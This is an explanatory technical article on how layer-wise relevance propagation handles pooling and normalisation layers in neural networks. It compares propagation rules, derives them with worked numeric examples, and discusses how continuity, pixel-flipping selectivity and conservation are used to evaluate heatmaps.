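# Pooling and normalisation layers in layer-wise relevance propagation

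## How relevance is passed backwards, and which layers the basic rule does not cover

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of methods for explaining individual predictions of a neural network. Given an image and the network's score for the class "cat", LRP divides that score among the pixels. It starts at the output and works backwards one layer at a time. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers, and researchers have since extended it to text models and to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The basic rule of LRP suits layers that compute weighted sums. Pooling layers merge a group of values into one, and normalisation layers rescale values by a measure of their typical size. Neither operation is a plain weighted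 sum, and researchers have proposed several competing rules for both.

### Networks and heatmaps

A feed-forward network passes numbers in one direction, from an input layer (for an image, the pixel values) through hidden layers to an output. Each unit, or neuron, holds one number, its activation. A typical neuron multiplies every activation in the layer below by a learned weight, adds up the products together with a constant, the bias, and puts the total through a simple non-linear function g:

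a_k = g(Σ_j a_j w_jk + b_k)

Here j runs over the neurons of the lower layer and k is a neuron in the layer above. In image networks g is most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves positive totals unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. A convolution is a weighted sum in which each neuron takes in only a small patch of the image and neurons at different positions share the same weights. It is still a matrix multiplication, as *When Explanations Lie* (2019) points out, so a rule for weighted sums also covers convolutions.

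People usually view the result of LRP as a heatmap the same size as the input, with colour showing relevance. Positive relevance marks evidence for the class, and negative relevance marks evidence against it.

### Messages and conservation

LRP begins by setting the relevance of the output neuron equal to the score f(x). Every neuron k then distributes its relevance R_k over the neurons that feed it. The portion that goes to neuron j is the message R_{j←k}. Two equations define the scheme:

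Σ_j R_{j←k} = R_k

R_j = Σ_k R_{j←k}

The first condition requires the messages a neuron sends to the layer below to add up to its own relevance. The second sets that relevance equal to the sum of the messages the neuron receives from the layer above. Together they keep the total relevance the same in every layer, a property called conservation, so the relevances of the pixels add up to f(x). Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to an electrical circuit, where the current that flows into each node also flows out, so the whole circuit balances.

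Conservation alone does not make a heatmap informative. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) gives two examples of heatmaps that sum to f(x) but explain nothing: one spreads f(x) evenly over all pixels, and the other assigns all of it to the first pixel. Whether a heatmap is informative depends on how each neuron divides its relevance, which the propagation rule determines.

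### Rules for weighted sums

The basic rule divides relevance in proportion to contributions. Neuron j contributes a_j w_jk to the total z_k = Σ_j a_j w_jk + b_k, so its message is

R_{j←k} = (a_j w_jk / z_k) R_k

Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, call this the simple rule, or LRP-0. Its weak point is the denominator. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, z_k is close to zero and the messages can grow without limit. The ε-rule adds a small constant with the same sign as z_k:

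R_{j←k} = a_j w_jk / (z_k + ε · sign(z_k)) · R_k

The price is a leak, since the constant absorbs part of the relevance. The αβ-rule avoids the leak by treating positive and negative contributions separately. With⁺ and⁻ for the positive and negative parts,

R_{j←k} = (α · (a_j w_jk)⁺ / Σ_j (a_j w_jk)⁺ − β · (a_j w_jk)⁻ / Σ_j (a_j w_jk)⁻) R_k, where α − β = 1 and β ≥ 0

(Bach and colleagues wrote the rule with a plus sign and α + β = 1, so a β of −1 in their paper is a β of 1 here.) Setting α = 1 and β = 0 drops the negative part altogether. For non-negative activations, such as those a ReLU produces, this gives the z⁺ rule:

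R_{j←k} = a_j w_jk⁺ / Σ_j a_j w_jk⁺ · R_k

To see how far the rules differ, suppose three neurons with activations 3, 1 and 1 feed a ReLU neuron through weights 2, 2 and −3, with no bias. Their contributions are 6, 2 and −3, which sum to 5, and the ReLU leaves this unchanged. Suppose also that the layers above have assigned this neuron a relevance of 10.

| Rule | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
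|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 12 | 4 | −6 | 10 |
| ε-rule, ε = 5 | 6 | 2 | −3 | 5 |
| αβ-rule, α = 2, β = 1 | 15 | 5 | −10 | 10 |
| z⁺ rule | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 10 |

An ε of 5 is very large next to a total of 5, and it absorbs half the relevance. In practice people choose much smaller values. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), for example, uses 0.001. A bias can absorb just as much. If the neuron above had a bias of 5, its total would be 10, the basic rule would send out 6, 2 and −3, and the bias would keep the other 5.

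No single rule works best for all networks. On a pre-trained image network, Bach and colleagues found that raising ε from 0.01 to 100 made heatmaps coarser and removed much of the negative evidence. Montavon and colleagues reported in their 2017 tutorial that the αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, an early convolutional network, while the z⁺ rule was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. Many users now apply one rule to the upper layers and another to the lower ones.

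The activation function g appears in none of these formulas. Once R_k is known, only the contributions inside the sum decide how to split it. Bach and colleagues drew from this a general condition for using their rules directly: the layer must have the form

x_j = g(Σ_i h_ij(x_i))

that is, some function of a sum to which each input adds its own separate term. A ReLU layer satisfies the condition, and so does a layer with a hyperbolic tangent in place of the ReLU.

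### Gradient × input as a relevance rule

Another way to attribute a prediction uses derivatives. The derivative ∂f/∂x_i measures how fast the output changes as input x_i changes, and gradient × input multiplies it by the input itself: R(x_i) = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i. No layers appear in this definition, but one can recast it as a layer-by-layer rule, and Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, do so in a few lines. Write x_i for the values that enter a layer and y_j for the values that leave it. The chain rule of calculus links the derivatives on the two sides:

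∂f/∂x_i = Σ_j (∂y_j/∂x_i)(∂f/∂y_j)

Multiply both sides by x_i. On the left this gives R(x_i). On the right, ∂f/∂y_j equals R(y_j)/y_j, because gradient × input defines R(y_j) as y_j · ∂f/∂y_j. The result is

R(x_i) = Σ_j (∂y_j/∂x_i)(x_i/y_j) R(y_j)

with 0/0 counted as 0.

For a weighted sum, ∂y_j/∂x_i is the weight w_ij, and the formula becomes the basic rule. A ReLU has slope 1 when it is active and passes relevance through unchanged; when it is inactive, it outputs zero and has no relevance to pass. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) applied the basic rule through successive layers and found that the activation in the denominator of one step cancels the same activation in the numerator of the next, leaving gradient × input at the input layer. Their proof requires piecewise linear activation functions, like the ReLU, and biases included in the denominators.

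The two methods give different results when the activation function is curved. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that LRP with a negligible ε still follows the chain rule, except that it replaces the slope of the activation function with the ratio of its output to its input. For example, at an input of 2, the hyperbolic tangent has a slope of about 0.07, but its output is 0.96, so the ratio is 0.48.

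Gradient × input is useful for comparing rules because it provides a propagation rule for every differentiable layer. One can then check whether the total relevance of a layer's inputs, Σ_i R(x_i), equals that of its outputs, Σ_j R(y_j). If the totals differ, the layer creates or destroys relevance. Ali and colleagues used this check to find the parts of a transformer that needed their own rules.

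### Taylor expansions and root points

Several of the special rules rest on a Taylor expansion. A first-order expansion approximates a function near a chosen point x̃ by its value and slopes there:

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σ_i (∂f/∂x_i at x̃) · (x_i − x̃_i)

If f(x̃) = 0, the point x̃ is a root point. The first term is then zero and the remaining terms, one for each input, add up to roughly f(x), so they can serve as relevances. In their 2015 paper, Montavon and colleagues give the example of a picture of a building, where a good root point would be the same picture with only the building blurred out. (Gradient × input is similar, but it takes the slopes at x itself and compares x with an all-zero input, dropping f(0) and the approximation error.) Searching for a nearby root point of an entire deep network is slow and may fail. A root point very close to x can also look identical to the original image,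 in which case the difference between them explains nothing.

Deep Taylor decomposition, the method of that 2015 paper, avoids the search by expanding one neuron at a time. It treats the relevance R_k as the neuron's activation multiplied by a constant, which is 10/5 = 2 in the example above, and looks for a root point of this function. For a layer fed by ReLUs, it shrinks all inputs with positive weights by the same factor until the neuron's output reaches zero. In the example, the positive contributions add up to 8 and the negative one is −3, so the output reaches zero when the two positive contributions have shrunk to three-eighths of their size. They have then lost 3.75 and 1.25, and multiplying these losses by 2 gives 7.5 and 2.5, the same messages as the z⁺ rule. The method repeats this step layer by layer until it reaches the pixels.

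How well this derivation justifies a rule is open to dispute. Sixt and Landgraf (2022) proved in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that the method reduces to gradient × input if the root points stay fixed under small changes of a layer's input. If the root points may vary with the input, a suitable choice of them can justify any explanation. The expansion is valid only in the region around the input where the network is linear, but they also found many root points outside that region in a small test network. A Taylor derivation therefore shows where a rule comes from, and experiments are needed to determine whether the rule is good.

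### What pooling and normalisation compute

A pooling layer divides its inputs into groups, called pools, and replaces each pool by a single value. In a convolutional network a pool is typically a small square of neighbouring positions. The three forms that matter here are

max-pooling: y = max_j x_j

sum-pooling: y = Σ_j x_j

l_p-pooling: y = (Σ_j x_j^p)^(1/p), for x_j ≥ 0 and p ≥ 1

P-norm pooling equals sum-pooling at p = 1 and approaches max-pooling as p grows. For activations 3 and 4, it gives 7 at p = 1, 5 at p = 2, about 4.02 at p = 10, and 4 in the limit. Some definitions divide the sum by the number of neurons before taking the p-th root, which gives average-pooling instead of sum-pooling at p = 1.

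Normalisation layers keep activations within a workable range. Local response normalisation, common in the convolutional networks of the early 2010s, divides each activation by a quantity that grows with the squares of neighbouring activations. Batch normalisation subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. After training, the mean and standard deviation are stored constants. Layer normalisation, the usual choice in transformers, also subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, but it computes both from each input's own activations.

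### Where the basic rule stalls

The basic rule covers sum-pooling, because it is a weighted sum with every weight equal to 1. A maximum has no fixed weights. For the pool with activations 3 and 4, the output can be written as 0 × 3 + 1 × 4 or as 4/7 × 3 + 4/7 × 4. Both sums equal 4, and the basic rule conserves relevance under both, but the first gives all the relevance to the larger activation and the second splits it 3 to 4. Nothing in the network determines which set of weights to use.

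Bach and colleagues gave a reason to assign all of a max-pooling layer's relevance to the largest input. Pooling with a finite p fits their condition, with h(x) = x^p inside the sum and the p-th root outside, so each input neuron's share is x_j^p divided by the sum of these powers. As p grows, the share of the largest activation tends to 1. Gradient × input gives the same result, because the maximum has slope 1 in its largest input and 0 in the rest. Their argument is reasonable, but it depends on accepting x^p as the right measure of a contribution.

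With normalisation the obstacle is the denominator. Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, write local response normalisation as

y_k = x_k / (1 + b Σ_i x_i²)^c

where the sum runs over the neuron and its neighbours, and b and c are constants. Take b = c = 1 for easy arithmetic, with x_1 = 2 and a single neighbour x_2 = 1. Then y_1 = 2/6, or 0.33. If the neighbour rises to 3, y_1 falls to 2/14, or 0.14. The neighbour plainly affects the result, but it adds no term to any sum, so the basic rule has nothing to measure its share by.

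Gradient × input does assign shares here, but they are useless. With x_2 = 1 again and a relevance of 1 on y_1, the formula gives −1/3 to each of the two neurons, so the total relevance changes from 1 to −2/3. This happens because, at these values, the squares in the denominator make y_1 fall when either activation rises.

The basic rule fails in a different way for batch normalisation. With a stored mean and standard deviation, the formula in *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) is linear apart from a constant shift, so the rule applies in principle. But the subtracted mean acts as a bias. For example, an activation of 5, a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, with no further scaling or shift, give an output of 1. The basic rule then multiplies the relevance by 5/1 as it passes it back, so relevance is not conserved.

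### The choices on offer

In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues list two options each for max-pooling and normalisation layers. In max-pooling, all relevance can go to the most active neuron in the pool, as in the original LRP paper, or it can be divided in proportion to the activations. They recommend proportional division for l_p-pooling in general because it keeps explanations continuous, meaning that nearly identical inputs receive nearly identical explanations. A normalisation layer can be ignored, so that relevance passes straight through it, or handled with the Taylor expansion of Binder and colleagues. According to the tutorial, the expansion somewhat improves selectivity, which is how quickly the output falls when the most relevant inputs are removed. For those who can train a new network, the tutorial recommends sum- or average-pooling rather than max-pooling.

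The tutorial attributes the practice of ignoring normalisation to the original paper by Bach and colleagues. This is slightly oversimplified, since that paper already suggests a Taylor approximation for local renormalisation. The 2015 deep Taylor paper, however, bypassed normalisation layers in its experiments on large image networks.

No single option has become standard for either pooling or normalisation layers. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) still sends all relevance to the largest activation in max-pooling layers, although the 2017 tutorial recommended otherwise. It merges normalisation layers into adjacent linear or convolutional layers, which it describes as common practice but which the 2017 list does not include.

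## How continuity and selectivity are measured

To choose between two rules for a pooling or normalisation layer, researchers need a way to judge which produces the better heatmap. The true relevance of a pixel is usually unknown, so they test for properties that a good explanation should have. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues proposed two such properties, continuity and selectivity, and a way to measure each.

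### Continuity

The tutorial assumes that the network's output itself changes smoothly, and measures the worst violation of continuity by

max over x ≠ x′ of ‖R(x) − R(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖₂

The numerator is the sum of the absolute changes in relevance over all inputs. The denominator is the Euclidean distance between the two images. A low ratio means small changes in the image produce only small changes in the heatmap.

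A continuous prediction can have a discontinuous explanation. For example, the smallest possible max-pooling layer computes f = max(x_1, x_2). Gradient × input gives relevances of 3 and 0 at the input (3, 2.99), but 0 and 3 at (2.99, 3). The output is 3 at both points. The relevances change by 6 in total while the input moves by only 0.014, so the change in relevance divided by the change in input is about 424. This quotient grows without limit as the two input points move closer together.

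Max-pooling is not the only cause, because ReLUs can produce the same jump. Montavon and colleagues wrote the function as a small ReLU network:

f(x) = max(0, ½ max(0, x_1 − x_2) + ½ max(0, x_2 − x_1) + ½ max(0, x_1 + x_2))

At (3, 2.99) the hidden neuron for x_1 − x_2 has an activation of 0.01 and a relevance of 0.005. The basic rule divides its contributions, 3 and −2.99, by their total of 0.01, so the neuron sends 1.5 to x_1 and −1.495 to x_2. As soon as x_1 falls below x_2, the neuron switches off and both messages disappear. Under the z⁺ rule the neuron sends its whole 0.005 to x_1, and this message shrinks gradually to zero as the neuron switches off. For the whole network the z⁺ rule gives 1.505 and 1.495 at the first input, and the same two values in reverse order at the second. The quotient between these inputs is about 1.4.

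Whether LRP is continuous depends on the propagation rule. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, trace the jumps in gradient heatmaps to a factor that is 1 for an active ReLU and 0 for an inactive one. They argue that LRP lacks this factor because it passes relevance through the ReLU unchanged. That argument holds for the z⁺ rule, but the denominator in the basic rule reintroduces the jump. A small positive ε only turns the jump into a very steep slope. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, mark LRP as continuous without distinguishing between its rules, which overstates the continuity of the basic rule.

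Searching all pairs of images is infeasible for a realistic network, so Montavon and colleagues tested continuity along a single sequence of images. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and moved a 2 across the input from left to right. At each position they added up the relevance in each of four quadrants. The network's score for "2" varied relatively little as the digit moved. The quadrant totals varied strongly under sensitivity analysis, which uses the squared derivative as relevance, and under simple Taylor decomposition, which equals gradient × input for ReLU networks without biases. Only deep Taylor LRP, which uses the z⁺ rule in the hidden layers, gave reasonably smooth curves.

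This illustration uses one digit and one network, and readers have to compare the curves by eye. It is also a lenient test for pooling rules, because a jump in a max-pooling layer moves relevance between neighbouring positions, and a sum over a whole quadrant can hide that.

Later measures, such as the discrete local Lipschitz continuity in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025), take the maximum only over inputs within a small radius of the one under study. This measure uses straight-line distance in the numerator as well.

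Max-sensitivity, another measure that Sarpong and Commey describe, drops the denominator and reports the largest change in the heatmap within a given radius. Even local measures take a lot of computation, so *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) used 1,000 images to test whether heatmaps reflect the model, but only 100 to test their robustness to noise. Sampling can also miss the worst cases, so an estimated maximum is a lower bound on the true maximum.

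A low quotient does not make a heatmap informative. A method that returns the same heatmap for every image scores a perfect 0 and explains nothing. Requiring conservation does not solve the problem. If the relevances add up to f(x), then

‖R(x) − R(x′)‖₁ ≥ |f(x) − f(x′)|

and the quotient cannot fall below the steepness of f itself. The two uninformative heatmaps from the deep Taylor paper, with f(x) spread evenly or given entirely to the first pixel, reach this lower limit exactly. By the quotient alone, they are the best that any conserving method can produce.

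### Selectivity and pixel-flipping

The usual test of selectivity is pixel-flipping, which Bach and colleagues introduced for binary images. Samek and colleagues extended it to colour photographs by altering small regions instead of single pixels. The procedure has five steps:

1. Rank the inputs from most to least relevant.
2. Record the network's score for the class.
3. Remove the most relevant input that remains, for example by setting it to black.
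4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no inputs remain, and record the final score.
5. Plot the scores in order and take the area under the curve.

A low area is good because it means the score fell early. Suppose three inputs contribute 6, 3 and 1 to a score of 10. Removing them in that order gives scores of 10, 4, 1 and 0, with an average of 3.75. The reverse order gives 10, 9, 6 and 0, with an average of 6.25. For text, researchers remove a word by setting its vector to zero.

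Montavon and colleagues applied pixel-flipping to their MNIST network, setting the most relevant 4 × 4 patch to black at each step. The score fell faster with deep Taylor LRP than with sensitivity analysis or simple Taylor decomposition. They also recommend pixel-flipping for choosing among LRP rules, and Binder and colleagues used it to compare rules for local response normalisation. Showing that a rule chosen this way is better requires a different test, because the rule was selected for its performance on this one.

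Current versions differ in what they remove and how they compute the score. *Playing the network backward* (2026) replaces values with a mean, 1,568 at a time, and reports the area under only the first 5% or 20% of the curve. A second version in the same paper removes patches of 39 × 39 pixels. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* combines deletion with its opposite, insertion, which starts from an altered image and restores the most relevant pixels first. The score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve.

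### How the method of removal affects the score

Montavon and colleagues warned that the result depends to some extent on how one removes inputs, and advised keeping the altered images as close as possible to real data. MNIST digits are white on black, so a black patch looks like empty background, but in a photograph it looks out of place. The score may then fall because the network has lost evidence, or because the image is unlike anything in its training data. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) added a random-noise comparison to pixel-flipping and concluded that both effects contribute to the fall.

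Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Back to the Baseline* that the choice of replacement matters even for a linear model. Setting an input to zero removes its weight times its value from the output, so gradient × input is among the methods that achieve the best possible deletion score. Adding random noise changes the output by the weight times the noise, regardless of the input's value, so the best methods in that case rank inputs by the gradient alone. The basic rule of LRP equals gradient × input for a linear model without a bias, so replacing inputs with zero favours that rule.

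Picard and colleagues then tested more than 15 methods on a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, with over 2,000 photographs. The deletion ranking changed depending on what replaced the removed parts of the image. Insertion rankings were steadier, but 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data. None of the existing replacements they examined removed information well while keeping the images realistic.

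LRP's rank can change with these choices. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, compared LRP with the gradient method saliency and with Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a reference image to the input. When they filled the removed regions with content from training images, Integrated Gradients came first and LRP second. When they used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, LRP came first and Integrated Gradients last. LRP also came first when they filled with training images but removed the least relevant regions first.

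Blücher and colleagues proposed scoring the gap between two curves, one made by removing the most relevant regions first and the other by removing the least relevant first. This score gave consistent rankings across 40 removal strategies. But when Picard and colleagues tried it on more methods and replacements, they still found some disagreement.

A steep early drop can mislead as well. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review, tested two image networks and found that Integrated Gradients produced by far the fastest initial fall in the score, but the curve then levelled off. The review links this to adversarial examples, which are small changes to an image that fool a network, and notes that LRP did not encounter them. A method with this kind of early fall would score well if only the area over the first 5% of the curve were measured.

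Covering the most relevant regions of an image shows less about the heatmap when the network hardly reacts to the removal. Blücher and colleagues compared two ResNet-50 models that had been trained differently. One of them still recognised heavily covered images with confidence because it had learned to ignore patches of constant colour.

In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with Faithfulness Correlation. This score is the correlation, across random sets of pixels, between the total relevance of each set and the fall in the output when that set is removed. Over 118 combinations of model and explanation method, mostly on vision transformers, the average correlation ranged from −0.072 to +0.085, while the typical spread between images was 0.23. They conclude that the score cannot separate good methods from bad ones on these models, because covering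 a region barely changes the output.

That conclusion is sound for individual images but somewhat too strong for averages. The benchmark used 100 images, and a spread of 0.23 between images implies a standard error of only about 0.02 for their average, so some of the small differences between methods may be real. The result also concerns correlations over random sets of pixels, so it does not show that every pixel-flipping test fails on transformers.

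Transformers allow a cleaner kind of removal. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches that exchange information through attention, so one can exclude a patch from the attention computation instead of painting over it. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared the two approaches on a classifier for breast MRI scans. With black patches, the best method had a deletion area of 0.346, hardly better than the 0.355 of a random ranking. With attention masking, the two best methods scored 0.336 and the random ranking 0.512. The study covers a single model with 57% accuracy and did not test LRP, but it shows that a comparison can fail because of the removal method.

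Two other remedies are inpainting and retraining. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found that existing tests often do poorly at separating valid heatmaps from random ones, and that filling gaps with plausible image content separated them better. Retraining a network on images with the relevant pixels missing brings such images into its training distribution. Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests, though it takes a lot of computation. Another drawback for LRP is that the heatmap explains the original network's prediction, not the retrained network's.

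A fair comparison of two pooling or normalisation rules should keep the network, the other rules and the removal method fixed. It should also include a random ranking and more than one kind of replacement for the removed inputs, because a rule that does better under only one kind has weak support.

### Why conservation is a separate test

Pixel-flipping uses only the order of the relevances, so multiplying a whole heatmap by 10 leaves the score unchanged, even though the relevances now add up to ten times the output f(x). The continuity quotient does depend on scale, but unhelpfully, since dividing every relevance by 10 makes the quotient ten times better. Neither measure compares the total relevance with f(x).

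The table shows how four heatmaps fare on the three tests.

| Heatmap | Continuity quotient | Pixel-flipping | Conservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for every image | 0, the best possible | Same order for every image | Fails unless f is constant |
| f(x) spread evenly over the pixels | As low as conservation allows | No ranking at all | Holds |
| A selective, conserving heatmap divided by 10 | Ten times lower | Unchanged | Fails |
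| Gradient × input for max(x_1, x_2) | Unlimited | Larger input first | Holds |

Localisation tests, which check whether the highest relevance falls on the object in the image, also fail to detect lost relevance. Nishankar and colleagues found heatmaps that located objects well even though their total relevance had fallen to zero inside the network.

Checking conservation requires only the total relevance at each layer, which Ali and colleagues used on transformers, and no altered images. Comparing only the final total with f(x) can miss errors that cancel out, such as one layer doubling the relevance and another halving it.

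## Max-pooling: all relevance to the largest activation

The oldest rule for max-pooling gives all the relevance of the pooled value to the largest activation in the pool and nothing to the others. If neuron k outputs the maximum of the activations x_j in its pool, then

R_{j←k} = R_k if x_j is the largest activation in the pool, and 0 otherwise

Researchers call this the winner-take-all rule. It goes back to Bach and colleagues, although they state it less directly than later papers suggest. Their formula, the limit for growing p described earlier, appears in the part of their paper on bag-of-words models, older image classifiers that summarise a picture by how strongly it matches a fixed set of typical local patterns. For neural networks, they only remark that max-pooling fits the same scheme.

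Neither passage uses the name "winner-take-all". It appears a year later in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016), which applied LRP to text. Montavon and colleagues also used it in 2017, when they credited the rule to the original paper. *Learning Domain Invariant Representations by Joint Wasserstein Distance Minimization* (2021) describes the rule as "commonly used".

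### The backward pass

The rule needs one piece of information from the forward pass, the position of each maximum:

1. During the forward pass, store the position of the largest activation in every pool.
2. When relevance R_k arrives at a pooled neuron, send all of it to the stored position.
3. Send zero to every other position in the pool.
4. Where pools overlap, add up what each neuron receives from all the pools it belongs to.

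For a pool with activations (4, 3, 2, 1) and R_k = 4, the neurons receive relevances (4, 0, 0, 0). If R_k were −4, the first neuron would receive −4.

The fourth step matters in networks whose pools share neurons. For example, a row of activations 1, 4, 2, 3 has two overlapping pools of three neurons, (1, 4, 2) and (4, 2, 3). Both pools output 4, which comes from the same neuron. If the layers above assign the two outputs relevances of 4 and 2, that neuron receives 6 and the other three receive nothing.

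### Why automatic differentiation gives the same result

Gradient × input also assigns all relevance to the largest activation in a pool. In the pool (4, 3, 2, 1), it gives the first neuron 1 × (4/4) × 4 = 4 and the others 0. Shrikumar and colleagues call this equivalence trivial, but it saves a lot of programming.

Deep learning libraries compute derivatives automatically, and their max-pooling layers already store the positions of the maxima. A programmer can therefore implement the winner-take-all rule by passing relevances instead of gradients to the layer's gradient function, which sends each value unchanged to the stored position.

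When a network contains only weighted sums, ReLUs and max-pooling, and the basic rule is good enough for the sums, relevance can be computed by multiplying the gradient of the score with respect to the image by the image itself (gradient × input). *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that, for linear layers, this shortcut avoids fractions and so needs no ε to stabilise a denominator. If the convolutional layers use the z⁺ rule, relevance propagation matches gradient × input only in the pooling step, and the heatmap as a whole differs.

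### Ties

The rule as stated does not settle what happens when two activations are equally large. For the pool (4, 4, 2, 1) with R_k = 4, there are three treatments:

| Treatment | Relevances | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| First position wins | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4 |
| Even split between the tied neurons | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 4 |
| Full amount to each tied neuron | 4, 4, 0, 0 | 8 |

*On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (Boustany, 2024) reports that when several positions tie for the maximum, automatic differentiation libraries assign the gradient to the first. In *Different behaviour when min/max reduce over all vs dim*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, Jake tested PyTorch's pooling on a 2 × 2 pool of ones and found that the entire gradient went to the top-left element. A reply in the thread calls this a bug, because PyTorch generally aims to split the gradient evenly, but adds that few people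 are keen to fix it. The documentation for PyTorch's *torch.amax*, which returns a maximum without its position, specifies an even split. Two programs with identical predictions can therefore produce different heatmaps if they handle ties differently.

Some researchers write the even split into the rule. *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2025), which predicts how much longer a machine will last, divides the relevance by the number of tied time steps so that the total stays the same.

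Giving each tied neuron the full relevance is an easy mistake that breaks conservation. Shrikumar and colleagues' max-pooling rule for DeepLIFT, a method that compares activations with those for a reference input, uses a factor of 1 for every input equal to the maximum. Taken literally, that formula counts the relevance twice when two inputs tie. Using the library's gradient instead of the factor, as they suggest, gives the right total. According to the forum thread, PyTorch's minimum function once had the same fault.

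Exact ties are common in flat areas of an image, such as the background of an MNIST digit, where neighbouring pixels have the same value. If ties always go to the first position, the relevance of a flat area shifts towards the top-left corner of each pool. Ties at zero cause no problem under the basic rule or the z⁺ rule, since a pooled value of zero contributes nothing to the layer above and so receives no relevance. In bag-of-words models a value of zero can carry relevance, and Bach and colleagues divide that relevance equally.

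How ties are broken matters more at low numerical precision. Boustany compared the training gradients of networks that differed only in how they broke ties. The differences never exceeded rounding error with 64-bit numbers, but with 16-bit numbers they were substantial for practically all settings of the weights. These gradients were taken with respect to weights, while heatmaps use gradients with respect to inputs, but both pass through the same pooling layers.

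### Arguments for the rule

Winner-take-all conserves relevance exactly. It has no denominator that could approach zero, no ε to absorb relevance and no bias term.

Winner-take-all also keeps heatmaps sharp. It assigns each pool's relevance to a single position, so any blurring comes from the convolutions. A rule that shares relevance among all the neurons in a 2 × 2 pool spreads it over four positions, and over sixteen after two such layers. The sharper heatmaps are useful for studying which details of an image a network relies on. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), which looked for classifiers that reach correct answers for the wrong reasons, used the rule in its experiments.

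Another argument for this rule is that small changes to an activation affect the output only if that activation is the largest. In the pool (4, 3, 2, 1), raising the second activation from 3 to 3.9 leaves the output at 4, whereas raising the first to 4.1 raises the output to 4.1. The rule identifies the neuron that determined the pooled value, which in some networks is what the user wants to know.

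### Max-pooling over the words of a text

Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *What is relevant in a text document?*, trained convolutional networks to sort posts from online discussion groups into 20 topics, using 11,314 posts for training and 7,532 for testing. The networks represent each word as a vector of 300 numbers. In the most accurate version, 800 filters slide over the text, each responding to two consecutive words at a time. For each filter, the max-pooling layer keeps only the strongest response anywhere in the post, and a final layer computes the topic scores from these 800 values.

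Each pool here covers a whole post, which the researchers cut off at 400 words. A two-word filter therefore has up to 399 positions, and the winner-take-all rule sends all of the filter's relevance to the one with the largest activation. This position shows where in the post the filter matched best. Giving the other positions a share would mark words that had no influence on the pooled value.

On a post about space travel, the network's heatmap was sparse and concentrated on meaningful words. The heatmap of a linear classifier based on word frequencies showed high positive or negative relevance for words such as "the", "is" and "of", even though the two models were about equally accurate (80.19% and 80.10%). Arras and colleagues attribute the sparsity to max-pooling. That is plausible, but the models also represent words differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pooling.

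They also deleted up to 50 words from each of 4,963 longer posts. Among posts that the networks had classified correctly, accuracy fell faster when they chose the words using LRP than when they used sensitivity analysis or chose at random. This is good evidence for LRP as a whole, but little evidence about the pooling rule, because both LRP and sensitivity analysis treated the max-pooling layer alike. Sensitivity analysis uses gradients, which pass through the same winning positions.

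Even in this network, the rule has a weakness when words repeat. The researchers also trained a version whose filters respond to single words. If a post contains "orbit" five times, such a filter responds equally strongly to all five, so they tie exactly. A program that breaks ties by choosing the first position would highlight the first "orbit" but not the other four. Deleting the highlighted word would leave the filter's pooled value unchanged, because the other four give the same maximum.

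### Discontinuity and the neglected runner-up

The main objection to winner-take-all is that a tiny change in the input can move all the relevance to a different neuron. The earlier jump between the inputs (3, 2.99) and (2.99, 3) is one case. More generally, take f = max(x_1, x_2) and the inputs (1 + δ, 1) and (1, 1 + δ), where δ is a small positive number. The relevances change from (1 + δ, 0) to (0, 1 + δ) while the input moves by √2 · δ, so the continuity quotient is

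2(1 + δ) / (√2 · δ) = √2(1 + δ)/δ

For δ = 0.1 this is about 15.6, for δ = 0.01 about 143, and for δ = 0.001 about 1,416.

The prediction itself has no such jump. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017) proves that when pools do not overlap, the outputs of a max-pooling layer change by no more than its inputs do. Dividing the relevance in proportion to the activations removes the jump from the explanation. *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks* (2019) derives a "max-take-most" rule for a smooth version of the maximum. This rule gives the largest activation most of the relevance but not all of it.

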